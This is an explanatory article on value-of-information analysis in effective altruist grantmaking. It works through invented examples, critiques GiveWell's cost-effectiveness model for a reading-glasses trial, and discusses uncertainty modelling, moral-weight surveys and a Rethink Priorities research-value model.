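# Value of information in effective altruist grantmaking and cause prioritization

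## How the value of information to a donor is calculated

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how money and time can do the most good. Most of the money goes to programmes that help people or animals directly, but some pays for gathering information. A donor who pays for a trial of a new programme may help few people that year, and justifies the expense by the better grants that ought to follow. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. The donor compares this gain with the cost of getting the information.

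Four organisations in the movement often appeal to the value of information. GiveWell, an American nonprofit, looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health and development and directs donors' money to them. *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026), published by GiveWell, reports that it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, specifically to inform later funding decisions. Rethink Priorities researches subjects from animal welfare to global health to guide funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a large grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life.

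*Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* (Cipriano and Weber, 2017) credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the Bayesian form of value-of-information analysis. In this form, a decision-maker holds probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. The paper credits Weinstein with proposing the analysis as a way to set research priorities in medicine. Health economists now use it to judge whether a health service should pay for more evidence about a treatment.

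### An invented example

Suppose a donor has $10 million and two programmes to choose from. Programme A yields 10 units of value per dollar for certain. Programme B yields either 4 or 14, which the donor thinks are equally likely, so B's average is 9. Without research, the donor picks A and gets 10 units per dollar.

Now suppose the donor can learn B's true yield before giving. Half the time B yields 14 and the donor switches to it, and half the time it yields 4 and the donor stays with A at 10. The average is 12, so the expected value of perfect information, meaning the value of learning the truth with certainty, is 2 units per dollar. Money spent on research can't be donated, so if the research costs C, the donor gives $10 million minus C at an average of 12, and comes out ahead only if that beats giving the whole $10 million at 10. The donor breaks even when the research costs 1 − 10/12,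 or 16.7%, of the budget, which is about $1.67 million.

Real studies give imperfect information. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. A favourable result raises the chance that B is good to 80% and B's average to 12 (0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4), so the donor funds B. An unfavourable result lowers B's average to 6, so the donor stays with A. The two results are equally likely, so the donor averages 11 and the limit falls to 1 − 10/11, or 9.1%. A study that is right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, even though the donor would learn something about B, because a favourable result would raise B's average only to 10, level with A.

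Research is valuable to the donor only if it could change their choice. If B's good case were 9.5 instead of 14, the donor would choose A whatever the research found, so the research would be worth nothing however uncertain B is. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (Heaps and Gavan, 2026) describes a similar case in health economics, an Irish analysis of the cell therapy tisagenlecleucel in patients with a type of lymphoma. At its list price of €301,762, the therapy had a 0% chance of being cost-effective by the threshold the analysts used, and perfect information about it was worth €0. When the analysts lowered the price in their model until the therapy exactly met the threshold, perfect information became worth almost €4 million over ten years, although the medical evidence was just as limited as before.

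Because the limit is a share of the budget, whether a study is worth its price depends on how much money the donor has. If the 80% study costs $500,000, it is worth buying for a donor with $10 million, whose 9.1% limit is $910,000, but not for a donor with $3 million, whose limit is about $273,000.

Sometimes the only way to learn about a programme is to fund it. Suppose the first $1 million spent on B would show which kind of programme it is. The donor gives up an expected 1 unit on each of those dollars and gains an expected 2 on each of the $9 million left. This is exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them, as opposed to exploitation, which means using the option that currently looks best. Exploration is worthwhile only while there are later choices to improve. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of someone who will buy coffee near the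 office every day for a year and might reasonably start by trying all five shops, while a visitor in town for one weekend probably should not bother. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours have applied the idea to whole causes and careers.

### The same calculation on real charities

GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of its top charities, the good they do per dollar, in spreadsheets where each input is a single best guess. These guesses alone are not enough to calculate a value of information, because they don't show how far off each one might be. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao (2022) spent about 300 hours adding this uncertainty for *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, their entry to a contest in which GiveWell invited criticism. They rebuilt the models of five charities in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with probability distributions, and replaced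 the point estimates with distributions that had GiveWell's figures as their averages. They used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for proportions. For most other inputs they used lognormal distributions, which stay above zero and have a long upper tail.

The widths of these distributions were partly guessed. In an earlier piece, *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Nolan made a formal Bayesian update where there was enough information about an input, and otherwise guessed with the help of the forecaster Nuño Sempere. A reader of the accompanying notebook, *GiveWell's GiveDirectly cost effectiveness analysis*, asked where the spread around one 39% figure came from and was told that Sempere had "guessed/eyeballed" it.

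The computer draws one possible value for each charity from its distribution and records the highest. It repeats this many times and averages the recorded values. That average, I, is the value that an informed donor, who always learns each charity's true value before giving, could expect. An uninformed donor can only pick the charity with the highest average value, and that average is U. The expected value of perfect information is I − U, and the largest share of the budget that could be worth spending on research is 1 − U/I. In the invented example, I = 12 and U = 10.

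The five charities were GiveDirectly (cash transfers), the Against Malaria Foundation (bednets), Malaria Consortium (preventive malaria medicine), New Incentives (small payments to parents who vaccinate their infants) and Helen Keller International (vitamin A supplements). The gap between I and U was 0.00774 units per dollar, where a unit is as much good as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The limit was 11.3% of GiveWell's budget. These two figures imply that the best draw averaged roughly 0.069 units per dollar, compared with 0.061 for Helen Keller International, the charity with the highest average.

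Since no study delivers perfect information, Nolan and colleagues advised spending about a tenth of the limit, or 1.13% of the budget, a rule they took from the consultant Douglas Hubbard. A commenter on their post asked what justified this fraction. The theory doesn't support a fixed fraction, because the right one depends on the study. In the invented example, a study that errs one time in five is worth more than half the limit, and one that errs two times in five is worth nothing. The same commenter pointed out that "budget" should mean all the money GiveWell expects to influence. If that were $500 million a year for ten years, 11% would be $550 million and a tenth of that would be $55 million.

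They then tried the method on a newcomer, the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats women with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, and also works on prevention and rehabilitation. In three days, Rokebrand estimated its cost-effectiveness at 0.057 units per dollar, a little below the leader's. Holding the leader fixed at its average and letting only the foundation vary, they found that perfect information about the foundation would be worth up to 17% of GiveWell's budget, more than the figure for all five established charities together. Like programme B, the foundation combines a slightly lower average than the leader's with a wide spread. Some of that spread reflects how quickly Rokebrand worked, and a hasty estimate that fully reflects its uncertainty will always make further research look valuable. The 17% figure also depends on GiveWell moving its entire budget to the foundation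 if the research favoured it. If the foundation could absorb only a tenth of the money, the research would be worth roughly a tenth as much.

### Valuing a single number

A study might settle one input to a model of a charity, but it rarely settles them all. Health economists call the value of settling one input the expected value of partial perfect information. The strict method is to take each possible value of that input, average over all the other inputs, and let the donor choose again. This takes thousands of runs of the whole model, so Nolan and colleagues fixed every other input at its average and let one vary. For the fistula foundation, the inputs most worth researching were the number of midwives trained each year and the share of a midwife's career spent outside the foundation. The shortcut is reliable only if the model is linear in its inputs, and Nolan and colleagues acknowledge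 that such models usually are not. A commenter also suspected that several of the foundation's inputs reflected the same underlying quantity, in which case a study of one would inform the others and the value of information should be calculated for them together.

*Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (Froolow, 2022) works through a calculation of this kind by hand. It starts from GiveWell's allowance for waste and error at Helen Keller International, which cut the charity's estimated value to 66% of its unadjusted level. If the correct figure were above 92%, the charity would overtake Sightsavers, the leader in Froolow's version of the model. If every figure from 32% to 100% is equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 92% is about 12%. Switching donations to Helen Keller International would then gain about $35 million over forty years, based on the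 $65 million a year that GiveWell was moving in 2018. The most anyone should pay to find out the correct figure is therefore 12% of $35 million, or about $4 million.

When Froolow used distributions that did not treat all the figures as equally likely, this question was no longer on the list of studies most worth funding, even though the data about the charity had not changed.

### How far to trust the figures

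Nolan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. When a distribution had an extremely long tail or a sizeable chance of negative value, they assumed they had made an error and "fixed" it, a habit they call an aesthetic bias. This matters more when estimating the value of information than in an ordinary estimate, because research has value only if it might change how charities rank, and those changes happen in the tails. They also didn't account for the models themselves being wrong, or correct for the optimiser's curse, which is that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

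Another fault comes from building each charity's model separately. A single draw might value a young child's life more at one charity than at another, which is impossible, and this makes the best draw look better than it should. They suggest adjusting the figures downwards but do not know by how much. They also model GiveWell's decisions crudely, with all the money going to one charity worldwide. They could find no detailed public account of how GiveWell divides its money, and they expected that using country-level estimates and each charity's funding gap would give a higher value of information. Because these errors run in both directions and their sizes are unknown, the 11.3% demonstrates the method but is a poor basis for a research budget. GiveWell judges trials with its own simpler model and has defended its reluctance to put distributions on everything.

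A result from two months before the joint work still holds. In *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, Nolan estimated the value of knowing GiveDirectly's exact cost-effectiveness. GiveWell measures programmes against unconditional cash transfers to poor households, in multiples called "times cash". Its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it would make a grant, was then 10 times cash. Nolan found that the information would be worth buying only if the decision involved 7 trillion times as much money as the information cost. GiveDirectly was almost certainly not better than the charities competing with it, so a precise figure was very unlikely to change where the money went.

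A commenter accepted the conclusion but doubted the odds. Such odds assume that the model is correct, and the chance that it contains a serious mistake is far greater than one in trillions. Still, only a very large mistake would change the conclusion. Nolan's estimate for GiveDirectly would have to rise about tenfold, and a different assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value raised it by 11%.

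### Four questions

Few appeals to the value of information come with a model attached. A reader can still put the same questions to them:

1. Which decision could change? There should be an identifiable funder and some idea of how much money would move.
2. What result would change it, and how likely is that result? Froolow's 92% is an answer of the right kind.
3. How much better would the new choice be? The comparison is with the counterfactual, what the funder would have done without the study.
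4. What does learning cost, delay included?

Delay is the easiest factor to forget, and it can cancel the gain from a study. Suppose the donor with $10 million has to hold all of it back for a year while the 80% study runs, and waiting reduces the good the money does by 5%. The average of 11 becomes 10.45, and the limit drops from 9.1% to 4.3%. If waiting reduces the good by 10%, the study is not worth having even for free. Froolow cites a 2015 analysis by Claxton and colleagues of streptokinase, a treatment given after heart attacks. They calculated that further information about it had been worth so little that health policy could have changed five years earlier, without several very large trials.

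Funders can also pay for information too early. Cipriano and Weber modelled hepatitis C screening in successive groups of fifty-year-olds, among whom the infection becomes rarer with each birth year. Screening will eventually stop being worth its cost, but a survey today would probably not change the current decision to screen. They show that the best plan in such a case may be to keep screening for six years and then pay for the survey.

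## GiveWell's eyeglasses trial and the dispute over its method

In May 2024 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $4.8 million for a randomised trial of reading glasses in India and Kenya. It published the spreadsheet behind the decision, which has numbers for most of the four questions above.

The glasses correct presbyopia, the loss of near vision that comes with age. GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024), the page that explains the grant, cites estimates that between 510 and 826 million people have presbyopia and lack glasses. From two earlier trials, GiveWell estimated that free glasses were worth about 15 times cash for workers in rural Bangladesh and 11 times cash for tea pickers in Assam, when its funding bar was about 10. It doubted these figures because the Bangladeshi workers reported their own incomes and the Assam researchers measured how much tea people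 picked, not what they earned. Both trials also recruited people whose work depends on close vision, and neither followed them for more than eight months, though GiveWell assumed that glasses last two years.

The new trial enrols about 10,000 people aged 35 to 65 in each country, whatever their occupation. Half get glasses immediately and the other half two years later. The main outcomes are household consumption and vision-related quality of life.

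### The calculation

GiveWell ran its model for future funding bars of 8, 10 and 12 times cash. With the bar at 10, it estimated a 70% chance that it would fund glasses even without a trial. If it did, it would spend $34.4 million a year, a "rough guess" equal to a quarter of what it thought such programmes could absorb. Its expected spending without the trial was therefore $24.1 million a year. A favourable result would raise that by $10.3 million, to $34.4 million, and an unfavourable one would reduce it to zero.

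GiveWell estimated a 5% chance that the trial would fail, for instance because of a pandemic, and a 70% chance of a favourable result if it didn't fail. The overall chance was therefore 66.5% for a favourable result and 28.5% for an unfavourable one. GiveWell then multiplied the 66.5% by the 30% chance that it would not have funded glasses without the trial, and the 28.5% by the 70% chance that it would have. Each product is about 20%. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trial would not change the funding decision.

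Finally, GiveWell assumed that glasses would be worth 11 times cash after a favourable result and 9 times after an unfavourable one, while its other grants would achieve 10 times. Either way, each redirected dollar gains 1 times cash. A gain repeated for ten years, discounted at 4% a year, is worth 8.11 times a single year's gain.

| | Money moves into glasses | Money moves out of glasses |
|---|---|---|
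| Chance | 20% | 20% |
| Amount moved per year | $10.3m | $24.1m |
| Expected amount per year | $2.06m | $4.80m |
| Gain per dollar | 1 times cash | 1 times cash |
| Value over ten years, as cash transfers | $16.7m | $39.0m |

On these figures the trial does as much good as $55.7 million of cash transfers. GiveWell's share of the cost is $3.8 million, so the trial is 14.6 times as cost-effective as cash, which rounds to 15. The same calculation with bars of 8 and 12 gives 14 and 13, and the weighted average of the three results is 14. GiveWell then took off 20% for the risk that the trial would mislead it and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid for it, and added 20% for the value of the results to other funders. The final figure is 13 times cash, and 70% of it comes from the chance of learning that glasses are not good enough.

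The Livelihood Impact Fund, another donor, contributes the other $1 million and also pays for the glasses, so the model includes no direct benefit to participants. If GiveWell had counted the whole $4.8 million as the cost of the same benefits, the figure in the middle column would have been 11.6.

### Testing the model

GiveWell appears to have counted the 70% chance of funding glasses anyway twice, once to reduce $34.4 million to an expected $24.1 million, and again to reduce the chance that a result would change anything. If GiveWell would have spent $24.1 million a year for certain, it should have used the full chances of 66.5% and 28.5%. If its choice was all or nothing, the two 20% chances are right, but each change of decision redirects the whole $34.4 million. Either way, the expected amount redirected is $13.7 million a year instead of $6.9 million, and the middle column doubles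 to 29 times cash. The value also splits evenly between good news and bad, so the 70% share for bad news comes from the double counting.

The $24.1 million is doubtful because GiveWell said on the grant page that it expected to make only "relatively small grants" for glasses without the trial. If it had entered a 0% chance of funding glasses in the middle column, the estimate would have been 49 times cash, all from the chance of a favourable trial result.

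The assumed gain of 1 times cash matters just as much, because the result is proportional to it. Halving the gain lowers the middle column from 15 to 7, and tripling it raises the column to 44. All three columns use the same gain, so averaging them doesn't test that assumption. Yet the grant page gives GiveWell's interquartile range for the programme, which should contain the true value half the time, as 2 to 41 times cash (5 to 41 in a footnote). The figures of 9 and 11 are also hard to reconcile with GiveWell's best guess. A 70% chance of 11 and a 30% chance of 9 average 10.4, but the same spreadsheet puts the value of glasses at 13.

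The design of the trial gives another reason to doubt the figure. GiveWell estimated that glasses must raise household consumption by 3% to reach its bar in Bangladesh, so a difference of 1 times cash corresponds to about a third of a percentage point. The researchers calculated that the trial in each country would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% effect after two years. Under the usual statistical conventions, that implies a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish glasses worth 9 times cash from glasses worth 11. The trial is worth paying for only because the true value may be much further from the bar, in which case the gain from acting on it is more than 1 times cash.

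GiveWell's recorded forecasts also support this. It gave a 55% chance that the estimated effect after two years would be at least 3%, and a 33% chance that it would be at least 5%. An effect of 5% would be worth around 16 times cash. So if the trial found an effect of at least 3%, GiveWell thought the result was more likely than not to be well above the 11 times cash in its model.

Other omissions make the trial look better than it is. The model discounts the first year's gain by only one year, although GiveWell did not expect final results until four years after the grant. Moving all the gains back four years would cut them by about 15%. The model also omits the harm of waiting. Suppose the trial led GiveWell to hold back the $24.1 million a year it would otherwise have spent on glasses, and glasses really are worth 13 times cash while other grants are worth 10 times. A one-year delay would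 then lose as much good as $72 million of cash transfers would do, more than the trial's estimated gain of $55.7 million. GiveWell can avoid most of this loss by funding glasses while the trial runs, but it planned to consider only small grants.

Correcting the arithmetic and the gain would raise the figure of 13, perhaps several times over, but a realistic allowance for delay could lower it considerably. The figure is too uncertain to rank the trial against an ordinary grant worth 10 or 15 times cash. The spreadsheet is more useful for showing that the decision depends on how much GiveWell would have spent on glasses anyway and how far their true cost-effectiveness might be from the funding bar. GiveWell considered its sense that the trial suited its particular doubts, as well as the model.

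### Progress since 2024

GiveWell had hoped to start the trial by June 2025, and expected the one-year follow-up to finish in June 2027 and the two-year follow-up in June 2028. The trial is running late. In the ISRCTN registry of clinical trials, the Indian entry, *The economic effects of free near-vision glasses* (2025), gives 21 February 2026 as the date of first enrolment, and the ISRCTN (2025) entry for Kenya gives 10 February 2026. Enrolment is due to close on 31 December 2026, so the last participants cannot reach their two-year follow-up before the end of 2028. GiveWell gave a 40% chance that data collection would finish by June 2028, but that date now looks impossible to meet. Both entries give March 2029 as the completion date, and neither has results yet. GiveWell also forecast a 60% chance that the results would lead it to make at least $10 million in grants for glasses by June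 2029, only a few months after the trial is now due to end.

The researchers tell everyone in the control group that they have presbyopia, and ICEH's *The EARN Trial*, the research team's page, acknowledges that some may buy glasses for themselves. If many do, the trial will underestimate the effect of a glasses programme. An unfavourable result would then be harder for GiveWell to interpret, and the possibility of such a result accounts for most of the trial's value in GiveWell's model.

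GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that it lowered its bar in 2026 from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which is below the figure in every column of the 2024 model. The benchmark is no longer tied to GiveDirectly, but GiveWell treats it as equivalent to the old "times cash". An effect of a little under 2% would probably be enough to meet a bar of 6, so the trial is less likely to persuade GiveWell not to fund glasses. Waiting for the trial also forgoes more benefit, because a programme that GiveWell rates at 11 to 15 times its benchmark is now about twice as cost-effective as the weakest grant it will make.

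### Trials that have already changed grants

*How does research affect philanthropy?*, a set of slides by Brown, a GiveWell program officer, describes two older trials that have had time to influence GiveWell's spending.

GiveWell spent $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, a charity that pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. Across the trial's 167 vaccination clinics, the payments raised uptake of the measles vaccine by 14 percentage points, of the tuberculosis vaccine BCG by 16, and of the pentavalent vaccine, which covers five diseases, by 21. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess. More than $100 million in grants followed, and the programme expanded to 11 states.

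No Lean Season, run by the charity Evidence Action, helped poor rural households in Bangladesh send a member away to work during the hungry months before harvest. Earlier trials had found that such help raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a larger trial, which found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 percentage points in 2018. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's bar for funding. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year.

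If GiveWell's other options were worse than New Incentives by just 1 times cash, redirecting $100 million was worth 25 times cash per dollar spent on that trial, before discounting. For No Lean Season, the same gain on $5 million a year for ten years is worth about 160 times cash per dollar GiveWell contributed, though others also funded the trial.

These are very good returns, but they come from examples that Brown chose to show how research changes grants. GiveWell's own modelling implies that most trials change nothing. The glasses model gives that outcome a 60% probability, and the invented trial that Brown uses to explain the method has only a 30% chance of a positive update. Calculating an average return would require the cost and result of every trial, including those that failed or confirmed what GiveWell already believed, and an estimate of what GiveWell would have done without them.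 The $100 million counts as a result of the New Incentives trial only to the extent that GiveWell would have withheld it without the trial. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) also presents examples in which a study affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and puts GiveWell's spending on new randomised trials at about $10 million a year.

That spending is now part of a larger programme. GiveWell's 18 information grants in 2025 came to about $39 million, or 9% of the $418 million it committed that year. That share is about eight times the 1.13% that Nolan and colleagues' rule would have allowed, and not far below their 11.3% limit. But GiveWell will mostly use the information to direct later money, and the later sums will be much larger. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*,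 puts Coefficient Giving's commitments alone at $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028, and $39 million is less than 1% of that.

Some of the information comes from surveys rather than large trials. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* describes a household survey in six Indian cities for Fortify Health, a charity that helps millers add iron to wheat flour. GiveWell wanted to know how much of the flour people ate and who in the household ate it. By March 2026 it had used the answers in deciding to renew the charity's funding, but it does not say whether it would have decided differently without them.

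### Best guesses or distributions

In its glasses model, GiveWell had to assume how much more good its money would do if it changed its mind. It could have calculated that figure from a probability distribution for the value of glasses. Since 2022, several critics have urged GiveWell to use distributions throughout its work.

Froolow, whom GiveWell identifies as Alex Bates, models cost-effectiveness for a pharmaceutical company and argues that effective altruist organisations fall short of normal practice in health economics. Froolow ran a version of GiveWell's charity model 500 times, drawing every input from a distribution. Sightsavers and Helen Keller International each ranked first in about a third of the runs, and three other charities split the rest. Froolow also listed research worth funding, such as a study of whether the causes of child deaths had changed since the vitamin A trials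 (for up to $1 million) and a repeat of an influential deworming trial (for up to $500,000). The distributions were rough guesses, and Froolow warned that analysts can partly determine their results by choosing the distributions.

Some of Froolow's advice doesn't require probability distributions. GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation mistakenly left out the deaths that bednets prevent indirectly. Froolow calculated that the charity would overtake the top-ranked charity only if each malaria death prevented also saved 1.44 other lives. GiveWell had put the plausible maximum at 1 based on its reading of the literature, so the mistake didn't affect the ranking, and a study of the exact ratio wouldn't have either.

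Other critics were more worried about how GiveWell chooses between charities. Noah Haber argued that the optimiser's curse leads GiveWell to favour programmes whose estimates are too high by chance, and that GiveWell should judge each programme by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of its distribution. Rao, one of Nolan's co-authors, argued in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* that putting distributions on only some inputs could mislead. In Rao's rough calculation, which pulled uncertain estimates towards a common average, New Incentives ranked second among GiveWell's charities when the model included an eighth of the uncertainty, third with a quarter and fourth with half or more. Rao has since withdrawn support for some of the post's arguments.

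GiveWell replied in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed to give 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs, and to run simple simulations for some models, such as those of its top charities. In one example, GiveWell estimated that bednets in Uganda were 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a range from 7 to 27. But GiveWell would keep its spreadsheets, which staff and donors can read without knowing how to program, and would still rank programmes by their best-guess values.

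GiveWell's main defence was that it already corrects for noisy evidence, one input at a time. For example, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%, so judging deworming by a pessimistic percentile as well would penalise it twice. GiveWell admitted that it had not always been this careful. To account for insecticide resistance, it had cut the estimated benefit of bednets by 59% in Chad and only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, using test results that were probably mostly noise. It also argued that simulations can't reveal a benefit that the model leaves out, and said it would give more weight to evidence from outside its models, such as expert opinion and a charity's track record.

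This answers Haber reasonably well but is weaker on the value of information. A best guess may be enough to rank two programmes, but it isn't enough to value a trial. On its page about the glasses grant, published eight months after the reply, GiveWell gave the range of 2 to 41 times cash, as it had said it would, but it left the range out of its calculation of the trial's value, where it was most needed.

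Using the range as it stood would not have solved the problem. It implies a one in four chance that glasses are worth at least 41 times cash. If the model counted only that quarter, with a gain of 31 times cash on the $10.3 million a year, the trial would be worth more than 160 times cash. GiveWell can hardly have believed those odds, since it gave only a one in three chance to a result worth about 16 times cash. The range is for the effect on income in the two earlier studies, while the forecasts are for consumption in a broader population, which the trial measures. Entering a few forecasts of that kind in the existing spreadsheet would have improved the model more than full distributions based on guesses.

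Since 2023 GiveWell has put much effort into checking its past estimates against what happened. *Looking Back to Give Better*, from June 2026, reports that its first $17 million grant to New Incentives was about twice as cost-effective as predicted. A programme of chlorine dispensers for drinking water, which had received about $65 million, had roughly a third of the expected users. A GiveWell-funded study in Kenya first found signs of the problem, and after further surveys in Uganda and Malawi, GiveWell did not renew the grant. A grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo performed about as predicted. Three grants are too few to establish the width of a distribution, but they are better evidence than anyone had when Nolan's team and Froolow were guessing.

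The largest revision supports GiveWell's point about what models leave out. Because of new research, GiveWell (2026) now rates GiveDirectly's cash transfers at three to four times its earlier estimate. Nolan's calculation had implied that a precise figure for GiveDirectly had almost no value, because the programme seemed certain to stay far below the alternatives. The programme is still below the bar, but the bar is now 6, and GiveWell is funding three pilots to test whether changes to the programme can raise its value further.

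## Research on questions that many grants depend on

Some questions are cruxes for many grants, meaning that a different answer would change many funding decisions. For example, whenever GiveWell compares bednets with a programme that raises incomes, it needs to know how much preventing a death matters compared with making a poor family less poor. A trial of reading glasses can improve grants for reading glasses, but it could redirect at most $34.4 million a year, whereas GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion of grants in 2026.

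### GiveWell's survey of recipients' preferences

GiveWell calls its answers "moral weights" and again uses doubling one person's consumption for a year as the unit. Until 2019, it took the weights from its own staff. That March, it gave the research organisation IDinsight $474,374 to survey people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana about their preferences. In *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, the page explaining the grant, GiveWell forecast a 35% chance that the results would lead at least four staff members to change one of their weights by 25% or more. It did not estimate how much money these changes would redirect or how much more good that money would do.

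GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two methods IDinsight used to estimate how much about 1,820 people valued saving a life. In the first, interviewers asked what people would pay for a medicine or vaccine that cut the risk of dying over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. For a child under five, the average was about $204. Two hundred such reductions add up to one death averted, so IDinsight multiplied by 200 to get $40,763, then divided by $286, the estimated annual consumption of a GiveDirectly recipient, to get a weight of 143. In the second, people chose between imaginary programmes, one saving more lives and the other giving more families $1,000 each. Their choices implied a value of $91,049 for a young child's life, or a weight of 318.

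Brown compares these results with GiveWell's weights before and after the survey:

| | GiveWell, 2019 | Willingness to pay | Choice of programme | GiveWell, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averting the death of a child under five | 47 | 143 | 318 | 100 |
| Averting the death of someone older | 85 | 118 | 167 | 100 |

Both survey methods put the weight for young children far above the staff's figure, but neither gives a dependable number. In the choice experiment, 38% of people (52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya) always preferred to save lives, even over $10 million in cash transfers. The estimated value of a life was about $201,000 in Ghana and $14,500 in Kenya, with standard errors several times larger than the estimates. Dividing by $286 again gives weights of about 700 for Ghana and 51 for Kenya, and the Kenyan weight is close to the one GiveWell's staff had chosen without a survey.

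The willingness-to-pay method requires people to understand small probabilities, but only 34% of respondents could tell at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, making an imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay. At that rate, asking about a reduction in risk 30 times as large would have produced a value of a life about 15 times lower.

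GiveWell therefore had to judge how far to move from its old figure of 47. It chose 100, a round number, to signal imprecision. It could have reached the same figure by giving 55% of the weight to the willingness-to-pay result, or 20% to the choice experiment, and the rest to 47, but it used neither weighting. It treated all deaths equally because it thought many people would find that reasonable. It also said that independent arguments for valuing health more highly had influenced the direction of the change.

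In *GiveWell's 2020 moral weights*, GiveWell (2020) said it did not "really trust the results" as a coherent picture of people's preferences. It asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and used their answers to set most of the variation by age in its weights. But it did not ask them to compare deaths with consumption, so it kept 100 as the average for malaria deaths below and above the age of five. The comparison between saving lives and raising consumption still depends largely on the decision GiveWell made after the survey.

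### What a better weight would be worth

The survey had little effect on grants at first. GiveWell reported no major change to its 2019 allocations and found that other plausible weights would not have changed its near-term plans much either. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says the survey led GiveWell to give more to health charities, but IDinsight ran the survey and does not say how much more GiveWell gave.

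The effect could be larger now that GiveWell considers a wider range of programmes. In a simplified example that holds the value of cash fixed, GiveWell (2025) calculates that doubling the value of consumption would move a livelihoods programme, which mainly raises incomes, from 6 to 12 times cash. A life-saving programme would move only from 10 to 12, because most of its value comes from preventing deaths. The 2019 revision for young children was about as large in the opposite direction, so it may have kept some livelihoods programmes from being funded. GiveWell is now spending two years testing whether to make more livelihoods grants (*How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026*, 2026).

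In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight another $299,083 to review newer literature and pilot better survey methods. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, it forecast a 70% chance that it would fund a new survey after the pilots, and a 15% chance that such a survey would then change the weight for young children by more than half. Together these imply about a 10% chance of a change that large. If such a change redirected 5% of a $1 billion budget and, as in the glasses model, each redirected dollar gained as much value as a dollar of cash transfers, the expected gain would be worth about $5 million of cash transfers a year. The pilots and a second survey at the 2019 price would cost about $773,000, so one year of better grants would make the research worth nearly 7 times cash, and later years would add to that. But the 5% and the gain per dollar are invented,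 and GiveWell has not published its own figures for either.

Valuing research on moral weights also raises a difficulty that the glasses trial did not. GiveWell does not think that moral weights have an objectively right answer, so it is unclear what perfect information about them would be. Even a donor who believes there is a right answer can get contradictory results. Suppose $5,000 can either prevent one child's death or double consumption for 100 people for a year, and the donor thinks that preventing the death is equally likely to be worth 50 or 200 of these doublings. Measured in doublings, preventing the death is worth 125 on average, which is more than 100, so the donor saves the child. Measured in lives, the 100 doublings are worth either two lives or half a life, which averages 1.25, so the donor funds the consumption programme. The donor's choice before any research therefore depends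 on the unit of measurement, as do the results that would change it.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that, in the new pilots, techniques meant to make answers more realistic did not make them more consistent than in 2019. IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions. About a quarter of people still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. The similar results in Kenya are some evidence that these refusals reflect real moral convictions and not just confusion, but GiveWell still has to decide how much weight to give those convictions. IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data.

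### A model of research meant to influence funders

In 2023 Rethink Priorities tried to calculate the value of research more directly, publishing a model for judging whether research that influences a funder does more good than giving the same money to a charity. The model measures good in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Its inputs are the chance that the funder changes its mind, the amount of money affected, the cost of averting a DALY before and after the change, the number of years for which the researchers can claim credit, and the cost of the research.

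One of its examples is a project that moves a funder from programmes costing $1,000 per DALY averted to programmes costing $100. The calculation goes as follows:

1. There is a 90% chance that the report will recommend a change and a 30% chance that the funder will then make it, so the overall chance is 27%.
2. The figures imply that the funder could redirect about $950,000 a year. Multiplying by 27% gives an expected $256,500.
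3. At $1,000 per DALY, $256,500 averts about 257 DALYs. At $100 it averts about 2,565, or 2,308 more.
4. The recommendation has a 99% chance of being right. A wrong one counts as an equal loss, so the expected gain falls by 2%, to about 2,262 DALYs.
5. The project occupies two and a half staff for eight weeks, plus three months of one person's time to find the funder. At $181,000 per person per year, that is about $115,000, or roughly $50 per DALY.

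Rethink Priorities presents the 257 and 2,565 DALYs as the results if the funder changes its mind, which is misleading because both figures already include the 27% chance of that happening. A reader who multiplied by 27% again would get a cost of nearly $190 per DALY. If the funder did change its mind, it would move the whole $950,000 and avert about 8,550 more DALYs. In the other 73% of cases, the project would achieve nothing.

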